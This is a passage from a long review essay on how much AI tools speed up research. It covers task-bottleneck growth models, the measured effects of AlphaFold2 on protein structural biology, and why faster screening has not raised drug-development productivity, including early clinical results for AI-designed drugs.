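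Past improvements in research tools offer some indirect evidence. Jones says that inverting a single large matrix for a statistical analysis would take a lifetime by hand and takes a computer a minute, yet understanding of the economy has not improved nearly as much. This is good evidence that speeding up one task does not speed up research as a whole by the same factor. It is weaker evidence about θ, since economists presumably spent little of their budgets on inverting matrices before computers. If a task takes 1% of spending and machines become 100 million times better at it, the overall speedup is 1.02 at θ = −1 and only 1.2 as θ approaches zero.

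Jones also suggests asking whether failure at one critical task ruins the whole result. In many fields it does, so a simple average of the tasks is the wrong model there. But a product is also zero when any factor is zero, so we can't use this observation to choose between the two models.

Agrawal and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Cavalli, which found that specialist laboratories hired more biologists to check and interpret AlphaFold's predictions after its release. We would expect this if easier prediction made laboratory work more valuable. The hiring doesn't show how much faster those laboratories produced results.

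Jones proposes using AI benchmarks to measure θ. In PaperBench, for example, AI systems try to replicate 20 machine-learning papers, and the work is divided into 8,316 separately graded parts. Researchers could vary the effort or skill applied to each part and record the effect on the whole replication. This would give a value of θ for replicating machine-learning papers. Medicine would need a separate estimate because these replications involve no patients or animals.

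### Weak links in the whole economy

A large speedup in one field may speed up the economy by less. Jones calls this a "double bottleneck" because tasks limit progress within a field, and slow fields then limit the growth of the economy. Charles Jones, a different economist, and his Stanford colleague Tonetti study this wider problem in *Past Automation and Future A.I* (2026), where they call the tasks that hold back total output "weak links".

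They measure complementarity with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which equals 1/(1 − θ). A θ of −1 corresponds to an elasticity of 0.5. They prefer a value of 0.3, or a θ of about −2.3, which implies stronger bottlenecks than 0.5 would. They base this value on studies of how easily machines can replace workers across the economy. One survey of those studies argues for an average of 0.3, while more recent papers give 0.4 to 0.7. Jones and Tonetti treat such estimates as upper limits on σ, because the estimates include the effect of firms shifting new tasks to machines.

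They also point to the share of American business income that goes to computers and related technology, which rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% in the late 1990s, then fell to 3.0%, even as computing power grew enormously. When tasks are complements, an input that becomes abundant tends to earn a smaller share of income. Economists could look for the same pattern in research budgets, for example by tracking what laboratories spend on a measurement as its price falls.

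Jones and Tonetti calculate that infinite productivity at all cognitive work, which they take to be a third of GDP, would raise GDP by only 18% if the elasticity is 0.3. The gain would be 50% at an elasticity of 0.5, and GDP would more than triple at 0.75. These gains are smaller than those in Benjamin Jones's model partly because the calculation leaves the workers and machines at other tasks where they are. According to Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), a later article by Charles Jones gives a gain of 19% even if AI replaces half of all inputs to the economy, which fits an elasticity of about 0.2.

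Their historical estimates suggest that growth came mostly from automating more kinds of work. The share of business tasks that machines do rose from about a third in 1950 to about 81% in 2023. If that share had stayed at its 1950 level while machines kept improving, productivity would have grown at least 87% less since then. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Charles Jones (2026) concludes that faster growth requires automating the vast majority of weak links.

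The historical estimates have an unusual weakness because Jones and Tonetti obtained the share of automated tasks by asking ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list the tasks in each industry and estimate when machines took them over. They find that machine productivity has grown at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than human productivity. If the true rate of automation was half ChatGPT's estimate, that minimum falls to 0.1 points.

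The two economists then simulate the future in a model where machines can take over both ordinary production and research. New ideas improve the machines, which produce more ideas. If automation continues as it has in the business sector since 1950, average income in 2060 is 13% above its present trend. Agrawal and colleagues report that an earlier version gave 19%, and the two economists describe their numbers as preliminary.

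If machines throughout the economy instead improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth passes 6% a year by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Income in the model becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. In slides from May 2026, Charles Jones gives a similar scenario in which growth reaches 13%.

### Objections to the pace of automation

The blog Bayesian Investor argues that even this scenario is too slow and expects growth of at least 30% a year by 2040. Jones and Tonetti list tasks that people seem likely to keep doing for several decades, such as rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten class and caring for a confused patient at night. Bayesian Investor expects that by about 2030 AI will be more productive than humans at whichever of these tasks growth requires, with general-purpose robots doing the physical work. The simulations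 use data that end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much effect from AI systems that can apply what they learn on one task to another.

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, objects to the model's structure. In the model, new ideas raise productivity across all tasks, but companies have strong reasons to direct research at the tasks that hold them back. The model also has no separate process by which AI improves AI, and no digital workers whose numbers could grow much faster than the human population. Coey adds that AI might make people better at bottleneck tasks without replacing them, whereas machines in the model can only take tasks over. Coey acknowledges that these extensions are much easier to suggest than to build.

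These objections are mostly about how long the weak links will last. Jones and Tonetti's own results partly support the critics, since growth explodes even with an elasticity of 0.3 if machines eventually do every task. Estimates of complementarity from past data don't establish how soon that might happen. But the objections don't show that an abundance of one kind of work can replace the others. Bayesian Investor also expects weak links to limit growth after 2030, though mostly in things like energy supply, with human labour no longer the main constraint.

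## What protein structure prediction changed and what it did not

The release of AlphaFold2 in July 2021 is probably the clearest test so far of how an AI tool that does one narrow task affects research. Google DeepMind published the code and 365,000 predicted structures for free. A year later it had published more than 200 million, covering nearly every known protein. AlphaFold2 was more accurate than biologists had expected a tool to be so soon. Every two years, a contest called CASP scores computer predictions against unpublished experimental structures. Up to 2016, the winning teams rarely averaged more than 40 points out of 100. AlphaFold2 averaged nearly 90 in 2020, and the assessors had long treated 90 as equivalent to experimental accuracy.

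In *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, Hill and Stein (2026) use the release of predicted protein structures as a natural experiment, because it changed conditions for some research but not for comparable research. In a database of well-documented proteins, only 8% had an experimental structure before the release, so the predictions were new information for the other 92%.

### Solving a structure by experiment

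To solve a protein's structure, a team first puts the protein's gene into cells that will produce the protein, then purifies the protein. In X-ray crystallography, the method used for about three-quarters of recent structures, the team next grows crystals of the protein and takes them to a synchrotron, a particle accelerator that produces intense X-rays. The crystals scatter the X-rays into a pattern, from which the team calculates where the atoms are. Mohnen and Gans (2026) explain in *How AI Impacts the Quest for Knowledge* that the pattern records the intensity of the scattered waves but not their phases, and the calculation needs both. Researchers usually estimate the missing phases by molecular replacement, which uses the known structure of a similar protein as a first guess. As a rule of thumb, the two proteins should share at least 30% of their amino acid sequence.

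Determining a single protein structure can cost $100,000 to $300,000, and many attempts fail. The Protein Structure Initiative, which ran from 2000 to 2017, obtained structures for fewer than 3% of the proteins it selected, at a cost of $66,000 to $138,000 per structure.

An AlphaFold2 prediction can replace this whole process when a biologist needs only the general shape of a protein. If the question requires an experimental structure, a prediction can serve as the first guess in molecular replacement or help the team decide which part of the protein to produce. But the team must still make the protein, crystallise it and collect the data.

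### Limits on accuracy

*AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses* (Terwilliger, Liebschner and colleagues, 2024) compared predictions directly with crystallographic measurements. Even where AlphaFold was most confident, the median error in backbone position was 0.6 ångströms, and about 10% of positions were off by more than 2 ångströms, which is longer than a typical chemical bond. Both figures are about twice those for two crystal structures of the same protein in different crystal forms.

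AlphaFold2's predictions also leave out ligands (molecules that bind to the protein), chemical modifications and the protein's surroundings. Many proteins change shape as they work, and it typically predicts only the default shape. A chemist may need the shape a protein takes with a particular drug attached, which an experiment can show. AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, also models small molecules, DNA and ions, but most of the data on AlphaFold's effects end too early to show what difference that made.

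Structural biologists seem well aware of these limits. *What Was AlphaFold?*, a blog post from the AAUP-NC Genuine Intelligence Project, quotes a survey from a later version of Hill and Stein's paper. Only 6% of the structural biologists surveyed trusted predictions enough to skip experimental validation always or most of the time, while 42% usually did not and 29% never did.

### Experiments continued at the same rate

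Predictions do not appear to have replaced experiments. Hill and Stein counted 61,638 deposits in the Protein Data Bank, the public archive of experimental structures, from 2017 to early 2024 and found no decline. More than 60% of the latest deposits used data collected after AlphaFold2's release, so laboratories were not just finishing old projects. Leading journals also kept publishing experimental structures at about the same rate.

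AlphaFold2 changed how researchers solved protein crystal structures. Among proteins with no detectable similarity to any already solved, the share of crystal structures solved by molecular replacement rose by 21 percentage points, from just under 50%. By early 2024, among molecular replacements that reported a starting model, over half of those for proteins without a close solved relative started from an AlphaFold prediction, compared with about 10% for proteins with one.

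Some 87% of the deposited structures had a close solved relative, so most teams already had a reasonable first guess. For the rest, the tool made the final calculation easier but did not remove the laboratory work before it. This helps explain why total output did not rise sharply. Mohnen and Gans found no detectable effect on the number of X-ray structures, although they found an increase in structures from cryo-electron microscopy, which images frozen proteins and doesn't require crystals.

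Researchers may also have become somewhat more efficient even though the number of deposits stayed constant. According to AAUP-NC Genuine Intelligence Project, the later version of Hill and Stein's paper reports that researchers now spend 40% of their time on structure determination, down from 47%. If they solve as many structures as before in the same working hours, each structure takes about 15% less of their time, and they have about 13% more time for everything else. This gain is useful but tiny compared with the speed of the tool itself.

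Habit may also keep the number of experiments up. Hill and Stein point out that structural biologists may keep doing the experiments they are trained for even when the results add little to a prediction. The continued interest of leading journals is some evidence against this, but that interest may also be partly habit.

The evidence on hiring is harder to interpret. Agrawal and colleagues cite Cavalli's study on the hiring of biologists, but Hill and Stein say it found that laboratories run by life scientists hired more computer scientists. They also say it covers the first AlphaFold, released in 2018, and laboratories that were working on structure prediction. The study therefore provides little evidence of how AlphaFold2 affected the people who solve structures by experiment.

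### Adopters and the whole field

The Innovation Growth Lab, which studies innovation policy, reports what looks like a much larger effect. In *AI in Science: Emerging evidence from AlphaFold 2*, Ampudia Vicente and Richardson (2025) found that researchers who built on AlphaFold2 submitted experimental structures at a rate 45% to 49% higher than a baseline group of other structural biologists. They identified the researchers who built on AlphaFold2 mainly by whether their papers cited it or work derived from it. They then matched this group with others who had similar publication histories, disciplines and locations, and compared how the groups' output changed over time.

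Even if AlphaFold2 caused the whole difference, the effect on the field could be small. Sun, Choi and Yin (2026), in *AI predictions and the expansion of scientific frontiers*, found that 20.5% of the structures deposited in 2024 came from papers citing AlphaFold2. If those teams would have deposited only 100 structures without the tool for every 145 they deposited with it, the tool raised the field's total by about 7%. A change that small is easy to miss in quarterly counts that already fluctuate. If adopters accounted for half of all deposits, the same effect would raise the total by 18%, which would be easier to detect.

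AlphaFold2 probably did not cause the whole difference. Productive researchers may be quicker to take up new tools, and researchers about to solve many structures have more reason to cite such tools. Hill and Stein describe a 2026 study by Yu which found that highly productive structural biologists were more likely to adopt AlphaFold2. Matching on past output removes some of this bias, but it can't account for a new grant or a promising project that the data don't record. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson warn that adopters could be more innovative or have more resources, and that a citation is better evidence of exposure to a tool than of regular use.

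Their figures for papers are much lower than those for structures. Researchers who built on AlphaFold2 published 2.5% more papers, and laboratories published 5.1% more, though the laboratory result was only marginally statistically significant. According to their summary, an earlier version of Yu's study found no increase in papers, though adopters' citations rose by 8%. So even the comparison most likely to favour AlphaFold2 shows only a small increase in its users' overall output.

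### Which structures researchers choose to solve

A tool can also change what researchers work on. Mohnen and Gans took about 530,000 proteins, measured how much of each one AlphaFold2 predicts with reasonable confidence, and checked whether experiments shifted towards the well-predicted ones. Deposits of experimental structures rose by 41% for proteins with usable predictions along their whole length, relative to proteins with none. New structures of proteins that already had one rose by 64%, but the number of proteins getting their first structure did not rise. Researchers used the predictions mostly to study proteins in more depth, for instance in new shapes or with other molecules attached. Structures with new folds became less common.

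These are relative changes, so they don't contradict the stable total, because effort could have moved from poorly predicted proteins to well-predicted ones. But Hill and Stein found that the average confidence of AlphaFold's predictions for newly solved proteins fell by about one point out of 100, whereas such a shift would probably have raised it. They also cite Qian, who found that within narrow classes of protein, structural biologists moved away from the proteins AlphaFold2 predicts best.

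Sun and colleagues reach a more favourable conclusion about research on unfamiliar proteins. The share of experimental work devoted to proteins unlike any solved before had been falling by 1.2 percentage points a year. It stopped falling after AlphaFold2's release, and by late 2024 it was 4.4 points above the earlier trend. The change was concentrated in papers that cited AlphaFold2 and in proteins whose structures it predicted with confidence.

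Sun and colleagues assume that the decline would have continued in a straight line without AlphaFold2, so they would credit it with the effect of anything else that halted the decline. Mohnen and Gans compare well-predicted and poorly predicted proteins in the same years, so they would miss a benefit that reached both groups. This difference in method doesn't fully explain their conflicting results, because Sun and colleagues see the change mainly where predictions are good, where Mohnen and Gans find no increase in first structures. The citation evidence doesn't resolve the conflict either, since people working on an unfamiliar protein have the most reason to use and cite a prediction.

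AlphaFold2 was trained on about 170,000 experimental structures. If it leads laboratories to neglect unusual proteins, later tools will have less training data in the areas where predictions are weakest.

### Research that uses structures

Most people who need a protein's structure are not structural biologists. The biochemist Andrea Pauli, for example, had found a protein called Bouncer on zebrafish eggs that was essential for fertilisation, but did not know how it recognised sperm. AlphaFold2 predicted the structure of Tmem81, a protein whose role in reproduction was unknown. This led Pauli's team to suspect that Tmem81 and two other sperm proteins together recognised Bouncer. The team still needed laboratory experiments to confirm the idea, and published the result in 2024.

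To see how common such cases are, Hill and Stein compared papers on proteins that had an experimental structure before July 2021 with papers on proteins that did not, excluding papers that reported structures. Proteins with a structure had about nine times as many papers each, so the researchers compared growth rates instead of numbers of papers. This assumes that research on the two groups would have grown at the same rate without AlphaFold2.

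That assumption might be wrong, because scientists may already have been turning to less familiar proteins. In a March 2026 draft, Hill and Stein found a slight drift towards unsolved proteins before the release. They extended this earlier trend forward and found that research on unsolved proteins still rose significantly above it. Their main estimate, a rise of about 23% relative to solved proteins, compares averages before and after the release. It does not appear to correct for the earlier drift, which may account for part of the rise.

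The April version uses a slightly different set of proteins and measures changes from 2020 instead of 2021. It shows almost no earlier drift and puts the rise at 16% to 25%, depending on how one counts papers that cover several proteins. By 2024 the rise had reached 35% to 40%. The estimate falls to between 7% and 17% if proteins with a fairly distant relative of known structure also count as solved.

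Other evidence suggests that AlphaFold2 was responsible. By 2024, papers on unsolved proteins cited the main AlphaFold papers about 50% more often than papers on solved ones did. In a separate collection of papers that draw on structural knowledge, Sun and colleagues found that the share on genes without an experimental structure was 21.7% higher by 2025 than before the release. Similar papers in their data that didn't use structures showed no matching shift.

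The 22% rise is relative to solved proteins, so the total amount of research may have risen by less, or not at all. On Hill and Stein's averages, unsolved proteins accounted for about 44% of the research they counted before the release. If papers on those proteins rose by 22% and papers on solved proteins held steady, the total would rise by about 10%. The relative rise would also be 22% if the total stayed the same and about 5% of all papers switched from solved to unsolved proteins. The raw totals don't show which happened. They fell in both groups after 2021, probably because the database's curators take years to add new papers.

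Studying a neglected protein may be worth more than another paper on a familiar one, but the largest of these figures is still far below a tenfold rise in the rate of progress.

### The missing effect on drugs

Early in drug discovery, researchers test which small molecules bind to the chosen target. Hill and Stein counted these tests in ChEMBL, a public database, and again compared solved with unsolved proteins. They found no statistically significant change.

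These estimates are very imprecise. The April estimate is a 2% rise in tests on unsolved proteins relative to solved ones, and its standard error implies a 95% confidence interval from a 22% fall to a 34% rise. The March estimate is a 21% rise, with an interval from a 5% fall to a 53% rise. Both intervals include an increase as large as the one in basic research. A doubling is unlikely, but the data can't show that AlphaFold2 had no effect on early drug research.

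The intervals are wide because drug research concentrates on very few proteins. Only about 1% of the proteins in the sample had any recorded binding tests, while the serotonin transporter, a target of many antidepressants, has more than 16,000 results. ChEMBL also lacks much of companies' unpublished work.

If the effect is small, it may be because the unsolved proteins matter less for medicine. Structural biologists had spent five decades on the proteins that seemed most important. The database also includes proteins from yeast, plants and bacteria, many of which no drug developer would target. But Hill and Stein cite an estimate that drugs could act on as many as 4,500 proteins, and approved drugs target only about 15% of these. A general shortage of targets is therefore unlikely, although we can't tell from these figures how many of the untargeted proteins lacked a structure in 2021.

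Hill and Stein lean towards another explanation, which they call speculative. A structure may help chemists find molecules that bind to a protein, but they have little reason to look until biologists know what the protein does and whether changing its activity would help patients. Establishing that takes experiments in cells and animals. The number of papers linking proteins with previously unsolved structures to disease began to increase around 2023, as we would expect if this work has to come first. The limited accuracy of predicted structures may add to the delay, because chemists often need an experimental structure with the candidate drug attached.

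There may also have been too little time. The data end in 2024, about three and a half years after the release, and developers typically spend three to six years on a drug before testing it in people. However, binding tests come early in that period and can follow a structure quickly when the biology is already clear. Researchers had shown that HIV needs an enzyme called protease to replicate before others published the enzyme's structure in 1989. By 1990, a team had designed an inhibitor and solved the structure of the two bound together. Regulators approved the first HIV protease inhibitor in 1995 after an unusually fast review.

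The HIV case suggests that waiting longer will help mainly if biologists use the time to find out what the newly predicted proteins do. If the effect is small, the best explanation is therefore a later bottleneck, and the short time since the release is part of that explanation. If this explanation is right, binding tests should increase first on proteins whose role in disease has become clear since 2021. There may be early signs of an increase in patents. AAUP-NC Genuine Intelligence Project reports that the later version of the paper finds no significant rise in patents on previously unsolved proteins between 2019 and 2025, but 5% to 10% more since then. By comparison, earlier discoveries linking a gene to a disease more than doubled patent applications within four to five years.

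## Screening and design of drugs and materials

Drug companies used fast research tools long before AlphaFold2. Since the 1950s, they have made several early research steps hundreds, thousands or even a billion times as fast, and we can compare those gains with the number of drugs that resulted.

### Drug development stage by stage

*How to improve R&D productivity* (Paul and colleagues, 2010), from the drug company Eli Lilly, estimated the typical time, success rate and cost of each stage of developing a drug. Many later studies rely on its figures. Its model starts after a company has chosen its target. A "hit" is a molecule that acts on the target in a first test, and a "lead" is a hit promising enough to refine. Costs are in millions of 2008 dollars.

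| Stage | Years | Success rate | Cost per attempt | Attempts per approved drug | Spending per approved drug |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding hits | 1 | 80% | 1 | 24.3 | 24 |
| Hit to lead | 1.5 | 75% | 2.5 | 19.4 | 49 |
| Lead optimisation | 2 | 85% | 10 | 14.6 | 146 |
| Preclinical safety work | 1 | 69% | 5 | 12.4 | 62 |
| Phase I | 1.5 | 54% | 15 | 8.6 | 128 |
| Phase II | 2.5 | 34% | 40 | 4.6 | 185 |
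| Phase III | 2.5 | 70% | 150 | 1.6 | 235 |
| Review and launch | 1.5 | 91% | 40 | 1.1 | 44 |
| Whole process | 13.5 | 4% | | | 873 |

Screening tools apply to the first row of the table, and tools that design molecules apply to the first three. Phase II has by far the lowest success rate in the table. It is the first serious test of whether a drug helps patients, not just whether it is safe.

Deep Phenotype's *Sources & Evidence*, a compilation by the drug company insitro, cites a newer measured average of 80.8 months from the first human test to the application for approval, close to the 78 in the table. Estimates of success vary more. An analysis of over 21,000 compounds, also cited there, found that 13.8% of drugs entering Phase I reach approval, while the table implies about 12%. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) success rates listed in AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*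 are about 70% for Phase I, 33% for Phase II and 25% to 30% for Phase III, which implies that only about 6% of drugs survive all three phases. For cancer drugs, *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* puts the success rate below 5%.

### Where an improvement matters most

If AI made the first three stages instant and free, a project would take 9 years instead of 13.5, a speedup of 1.5 times. Spending per approved drug would fall by 25%. The saving is larger if we count the return investors could have earned elsewhere while their money was tied up. Paul and colleagues estimate that this raises the total cost to about $1.8 billion, of which the first three stages account for 38%.

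*Artificial intelligence in drug discovery*, a 2021 paper by Bender and Cortés-Ciriano, found that clinical success rates matter more than speed or cost. It also compared smaller improvements at every stage. In the version of this calculation that Szalay presents, each stage has either a fifth fewer failures or a fifth lower costs, whichever saves more. This saves slightly over $1 billion per new drug.

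By a similar calculation from the table above, a fifth fewer failures in Phase II would cut spending per approved drug by 19%, compared with 7% for Phase I, 8% for Phase III and less than 1% for each of the first three stages. Making any one stage a fifth cheaper would save at most about 5%. A fifth fewer failures at every stage would save about a third, less than the half that Szalay calculates but far more than better screening alone could save.

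Improving Phase II has the largest effect for two reasons. A higher success rate at any stage saves money at that stage and all earlier ones, and by Phase II a company has already spent a lot. Phase II also has the highest failure rate. This second reason partly reflects the method, since cutting a 66% failure rate by a fifth is a bigger change than cutting a 20% rate by a fifth.

Shaywitz (2026), in *AI in Drug R&D*, describes a newer Perspective in *Nature Reviews Drug Discovery* that Bender led and Shaywitz co-wrote. The Perspective again modelled equal improvements in speed, cost and success, and again found that improving clinical success would help most, especially around Phase II. Yet much AI work goes into finding molecules that bind to a target, because researchers have plenty of labelled data for that task. Shaywitz compares this to searching for lost keys under a streetlight.

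AI could also speed up the trials themselves. Deep Phenotype divides the 108 months from choosing a candidate drug to launching it into 54 months of treating and observing patients, 26 months of running the trials, 16 months of regulatory review and 12 months of preclinical work. By the company's own assumptions, AI could remove 40% to 60% of the time spent on running trials, which includes opening sites, recruiting patients and cleaning data, and 10% to 25% of the preclinical work. That would shorten the whole period by 11% to 17%, a speedup of about 1.1 to 1.2. The result depends heavily on the 54-month figure, which includes any recruitment that overlaps with treatment. If treatment and observation took up only 40% of the period instead of half, AI could shorten it by 15% to 23%.

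### A molecule that binds is not yet a drug

Databases such as ChEMBL and PubChem list more than a million biologically active ligands (molecules that bind to a target), according to the Perspective, but only thousands of drugs are on the market. To become a drug, a ligand must also dissolve, reach the right tissue in sufficient amounts, stay there long enough, have little effect on other proteins, cause no serious harm and make patients better. The chemists who developed rentosertib ran into several of these problems with their first designs.

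The two counts don't give a failure rate, because chemists make many ligands as research probes or trial versions of a later design. But they show that the industry does not lack ligands. Software can already search far more molecules than a laboratory can. According to Szalay, a laboratory screen covers about a million molecules and a commercial virtual screen covers a billion, while some companies' private virtual libraries hold a million billion or more.

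Even when a molecule binds to its target, its biological effect is uncertain. Yin, Fu and Wang (2025), in *Gaps between medical biology and AI drug discovery*, warn that developers of AI tools often treat binding strength as equivalent to effect on a living system, although different experiments measure the two. A model trained on one kind of measurement may therefore look accurate but still pick the wrong compounds.

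The Perspective also distinguishes validating a model from validating the process that uses it. Two models can have the same average accuracy even if one is better at finding the few compounds worth developing and the other is better at rejecting those with a serious flaw. Which model is more useful depends on the decision the team faces. Neither helps if the team would have run the same experiments and advanced the same compound without it.

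### Faster tools and fewer drugs per dollar

*When Quality Beats Quantity* (Scannell and Bosley, 2016) lists several past gains in research efficiency. Through the 1980s and 1990s, combinatorial chemistry let each chemist make perhaps 800 times as many drug-like molecules per year. DNA sequencing has become over a billion times faster since the 1970s. Calculating a protein's structure from X-ray data takes at least a thousand times fewer working hours than it did fifty years earlier. The cost of testing a library of compounds against a target fell tenfold from the mid-1990s.

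Over roughly the same decades, the number of new drugs approved per dollar of research spending fell. Scannell reports in *Eroom's Law and the decline in the productivity of biopharmaceutical R&D* that the number the FDA approved per billion inflation-adjusted dollars halved about every nine years between 1950 and 2010, a total drop of about a hundredfold. Scannell and colleagues named the trend Eroom's law, after Moore's law with "Moore" spelled backwards.

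The number of drugs approved each year stayed at around 20 to 30 until 2010 and has roughly doubled since, while spending grew enormously. Output per dollar has risen modestly since 2010, partly because companies now develop more drugs for rare diseases, each of which has fewer eligible patients. Scannell points out that an approval today is not the same achievement as one in the 1960s.

This history is strong evidence that a thousandfold gain at one step does not carry over to the whole process. The tools may still have helped, since output per dollar might have fallen further without them. Amdahl's law can't explain the fall, because it still predicts a small gain, so something else must have become much worse.

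Scannell's explanation begins with the industry's own success. When a drug's patent expires, cheap copies called generics appear, and any new drug for the same disease has to be better than they are to earn much money. Generics made up about a third of American prescriptions in 1994 and now make up over 90%. Companies have therefore moved towards diseases that earlier research failed to treat, such as advanced Alzheimer's disease and many cancers that have spread. Laboratory tests for those diseases also tend to predict poorly what will help a patient.

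### Why a better test can beat more testing

Scannell and Bosley argue that the quality of these tests matters more than the number of molecules they screen. They measure a test's predictive validity as the correlation between candidates' scores on it and their results on the outcome that matters. A correlation of 1 means the test ranks every candidate correctly, and 0 means it is no better than chance.

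Suppose that scores and outcomes both follow a normal distribution, as in the model, and that 1% of candidate molecules would succeed in patients. A company screens them and keeps the top one in 1,000. If the scores have a correlation of 0.4 with outcomes, about 14% of the molecules kept would succeed. Screening ten times as many molecules and keeping the top one in 10,000 would raise this to 21%. A better test, with a correlation of 0.5, would raise it from 14% to 23% without extra screening. If the correlation were only 0.1, ten times as much screening would raise the success rate only from 2.3% to 2.6%.

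In much of the range that Scannell and Bosley examined, an increase of 0.1 in the correlation helps more than a tenfold increase in screening, and it can even offset a hundredfold change. They suspect that many people in drug discovery would consider a change of 0.1 small or be unable to detect it. Large screens do help when the test is already good and successful molecules are very rare.

Adding a second test can make selection worse if it mostly repeats the first and has little connection with the final outcome. One strong test can also outperform several weaker ones. In an example where a tenth of candidates would succeed and each test passes a tenth of those it screens, a single test with a correlation of 0.9 with the final outcome finds one success for every 14 candidates screened. Three tests in a row, each with a correlation of 0.6, find one for every 70.

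Scannell and Bosley hypothesize that this model may explain how research became less productive as its tools became faster. In their account, good tests, such as animal models of bacterial infection and high blood pressure, led to good drugs, which removed much of the commercial reason to keep using those tests. The industry was left with diseases for which it had only bad tests. Even a modest fall in average validity could cancel a large gain in screening speed. Few companies can measure the correlations directly, because they would need to know how the molecules they rejected would have done in patients.

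Companies also have less incentive to develop better tests than to develop new drugs. A company can patent a new molecule, but once it has shown in early human trials that a new test led to a useful mechanism, competitors can pursue the same mechanism without paying for the test. Scannell notes that about 1,500 cancer compounds were in human trials in 2018, selected with laboratory models that nearly everyone involved thought were inadequate. Shaywitz suggests that disease foundations, public funders and groups of companies may have to pay for better tests.

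### Choosing the right mechanism

Daphne Koller, a machine-learning researcher who founded insitro, makes a similar argument about biology in the 2026 essay "Drug Discovery Has No Magic Wands". Koller argues that AI is helping chemists make "better keys" for the "wrong locks", as quoted in insitro's *Introducing Deep Phenotype*. Shaywitz explains that Koller divides drug discovery into three tasks: finding the mechanism behind a disease, making a drug that acts on it, and matching the drug to patients. AI has made the most visible progress on making the drug, because a laboratory can check a design quickly and cheaply. Finding out whether the mechanism was the right one may take a trial lasting years.

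Data on why drugs fail support much of this argument. Deep Phenotype cites a study of 640 drugs that entered late-stage trials between 1998 and 2008. Just over half failed, 57% of them for lack of efficacy and 17% for safety. Drug companies have tried improving molecules before. After they began testing early for poor absorption and related problems, the share of failures caused by these problems fell from about 40% in 1991 to about 10% by 2000, but efficacy did not improve over the same period.

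A drug can fail for lack of efficacy even if the company chose the right mechanism. Too little of the drug may have reached the diseased tissue, or the trial may have enrolled the wrong patients or used the wrong dose. Nobody seems to have measured how many failures each of these explains. However, drugs are about 2.6 times as likely to succeed if human genetic evidence links their target to the disease, which suggests that choosing the right target makes a large difference.

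AstraZeneca's experience gives some idea of how much a company can gain from better selection. The company imposed stricter checks on its targets, on whether drugs reached them and on which patients it treated. The share of its candidates that completed Phase III rose nearly fivefold, from 4% in 2005–2010 to 19% in 2012–2016. But AstraZeneca started from a low level. The Lilly figures imply an industry average of about 9% for the same stages, so the later rate was roughly twice the average. There was also no comparison group, and other changes at the company may have helped.

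AI could improve the choice of mechanism too, but Koller argues that it lacks the necessary data. Protein folding works much the same way across species, so AlphaFold could learn from structures in every branch of life. Findings about brain diseases transfer much less well between species. Deep Phenotype cites a study in which the two most widely used mouse models of Alzheimer's disease reproduced only about 30% of the changes in protein levels found in patients.

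insitro's writers estimate that switching off each human gene in each of a few hundred cell types would take about 10 million different experiments, roughly a thousand times the number of conditions that existing datasets cover. Koller doesn't think that researchers need the whole map, and recommends building models of particular diseases from new measurements of human biology. insitro sells research of this kind, so it benefits if others accept the argument. But Scannell and the Perspective's authors, who start from the industry's record, also conclude that better biological evidence is the main thing missing.

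Much of the industry is working on known targets. About a quarter of the drug-target pairings in the 2024 pipeline involved 37 targets. The number of new targets entering the pipeline fell from around 100 per year before the pandemic to 30 in 2024, even though the number of drug programmes had nearly doubled since 2015.

### Clinical results so far

If AI mostly improves the molecule, we would expect AI-designed drugs to outperform other drugs more in Phase I than in Phase II. The most widely quoted results, from the Boston Consulting Group, fit this pattern. HT World's *AI-discovered drugs achieved higher success rate than those by humans* (2024) reports Phase I success rates of 80% to 90%, compared with 40% to 65% for other drugs, and a Phase II rate of about 40%, close to the usual figure.

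The samples are very small. *The Omics‐Driven Machine Learning Path to Cost‐Effective Precision Medicine* reports 21 successes out of 24 in Phase I and 4 out of 10 in Phase II. The 95% confidence interval for the Phase II rate runs from about 12% to 74%, so AI could have made success much more or much less likely. The Phase I interval runs from about 68% to 97%. This is above BCG's range for other drugs but includes the FDA's figure of 70%, so even the Phase I advantage depends on which of these figures is used for comparison.

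The sample may also be unrepresentative. *A Risk-Tiered Validation Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Drug Discovery* notes that many of the results came from the companies themselves, and that "AI-discovered" can mean anything from one AI-assisted step to a process that used AI throughout. According to *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery*, Bender and colleagues object that most of these programmes used well-understood biology and chemistry. Such drugs should be less likely to cause safety problems whether or not AI designed them.

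Even so, a higher Phase I success rate would be valuable if AI caused it. Based on the Lilly figures, raising the rate from 54% to 87.5% would cut the number of drugs that must enter Phase I per approval from 8.6 to 5.3, and spending per approved drug by 18%. This assumes the extra drugs that pass Phase I are as likely as the others to pass Phase II.

Several AI-assisted drugs have already failed or been dropped. Bilodeau (2026), in *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?*, reports that Verge Genomics' drug for the nerve disease ALS did not get past an early-stage trial. *AI in Drug Discovery* adds that Recursion's REC-994 showed limited efficacy, and that Exscientia stopped a cancer programme after a competitor's data suggested the treatment would not work well. *Artificial Intelligence in Small-Molecule Drug Discovery* reports that the developers of DSP-1181 dropped it after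 Phase I despite a good safety record. Most conventional drugs also fail, so these cases alone don't show whether AI has changed a drug's chance of success.

The drug closest to approval is zasocitinib, a psoriasis treatment that beat Bristol Myers Squibb's Sotyktu in a direct comparison in June 2026 (Gardner, 2026, *Takeda's $4B TYK2 drug tops Bristol Myers' Sotyktu in head-to-head test*). AIAIAI.FYI expects an FDA decision in early 2027 and says that no AI-discovered drug had full FDA approval as of October 2026. Whether zasocitinib counts as AI-discovered is debatable, because its discoverers at the company Nimbus combined machine learning with physics-based simulation. It also acts on the same enzyme as Sotyktu, TYK2, so the result suggests that computation can help produce a better drug for a known mechanism, but it doesn't show that AI can find new mechanisms.

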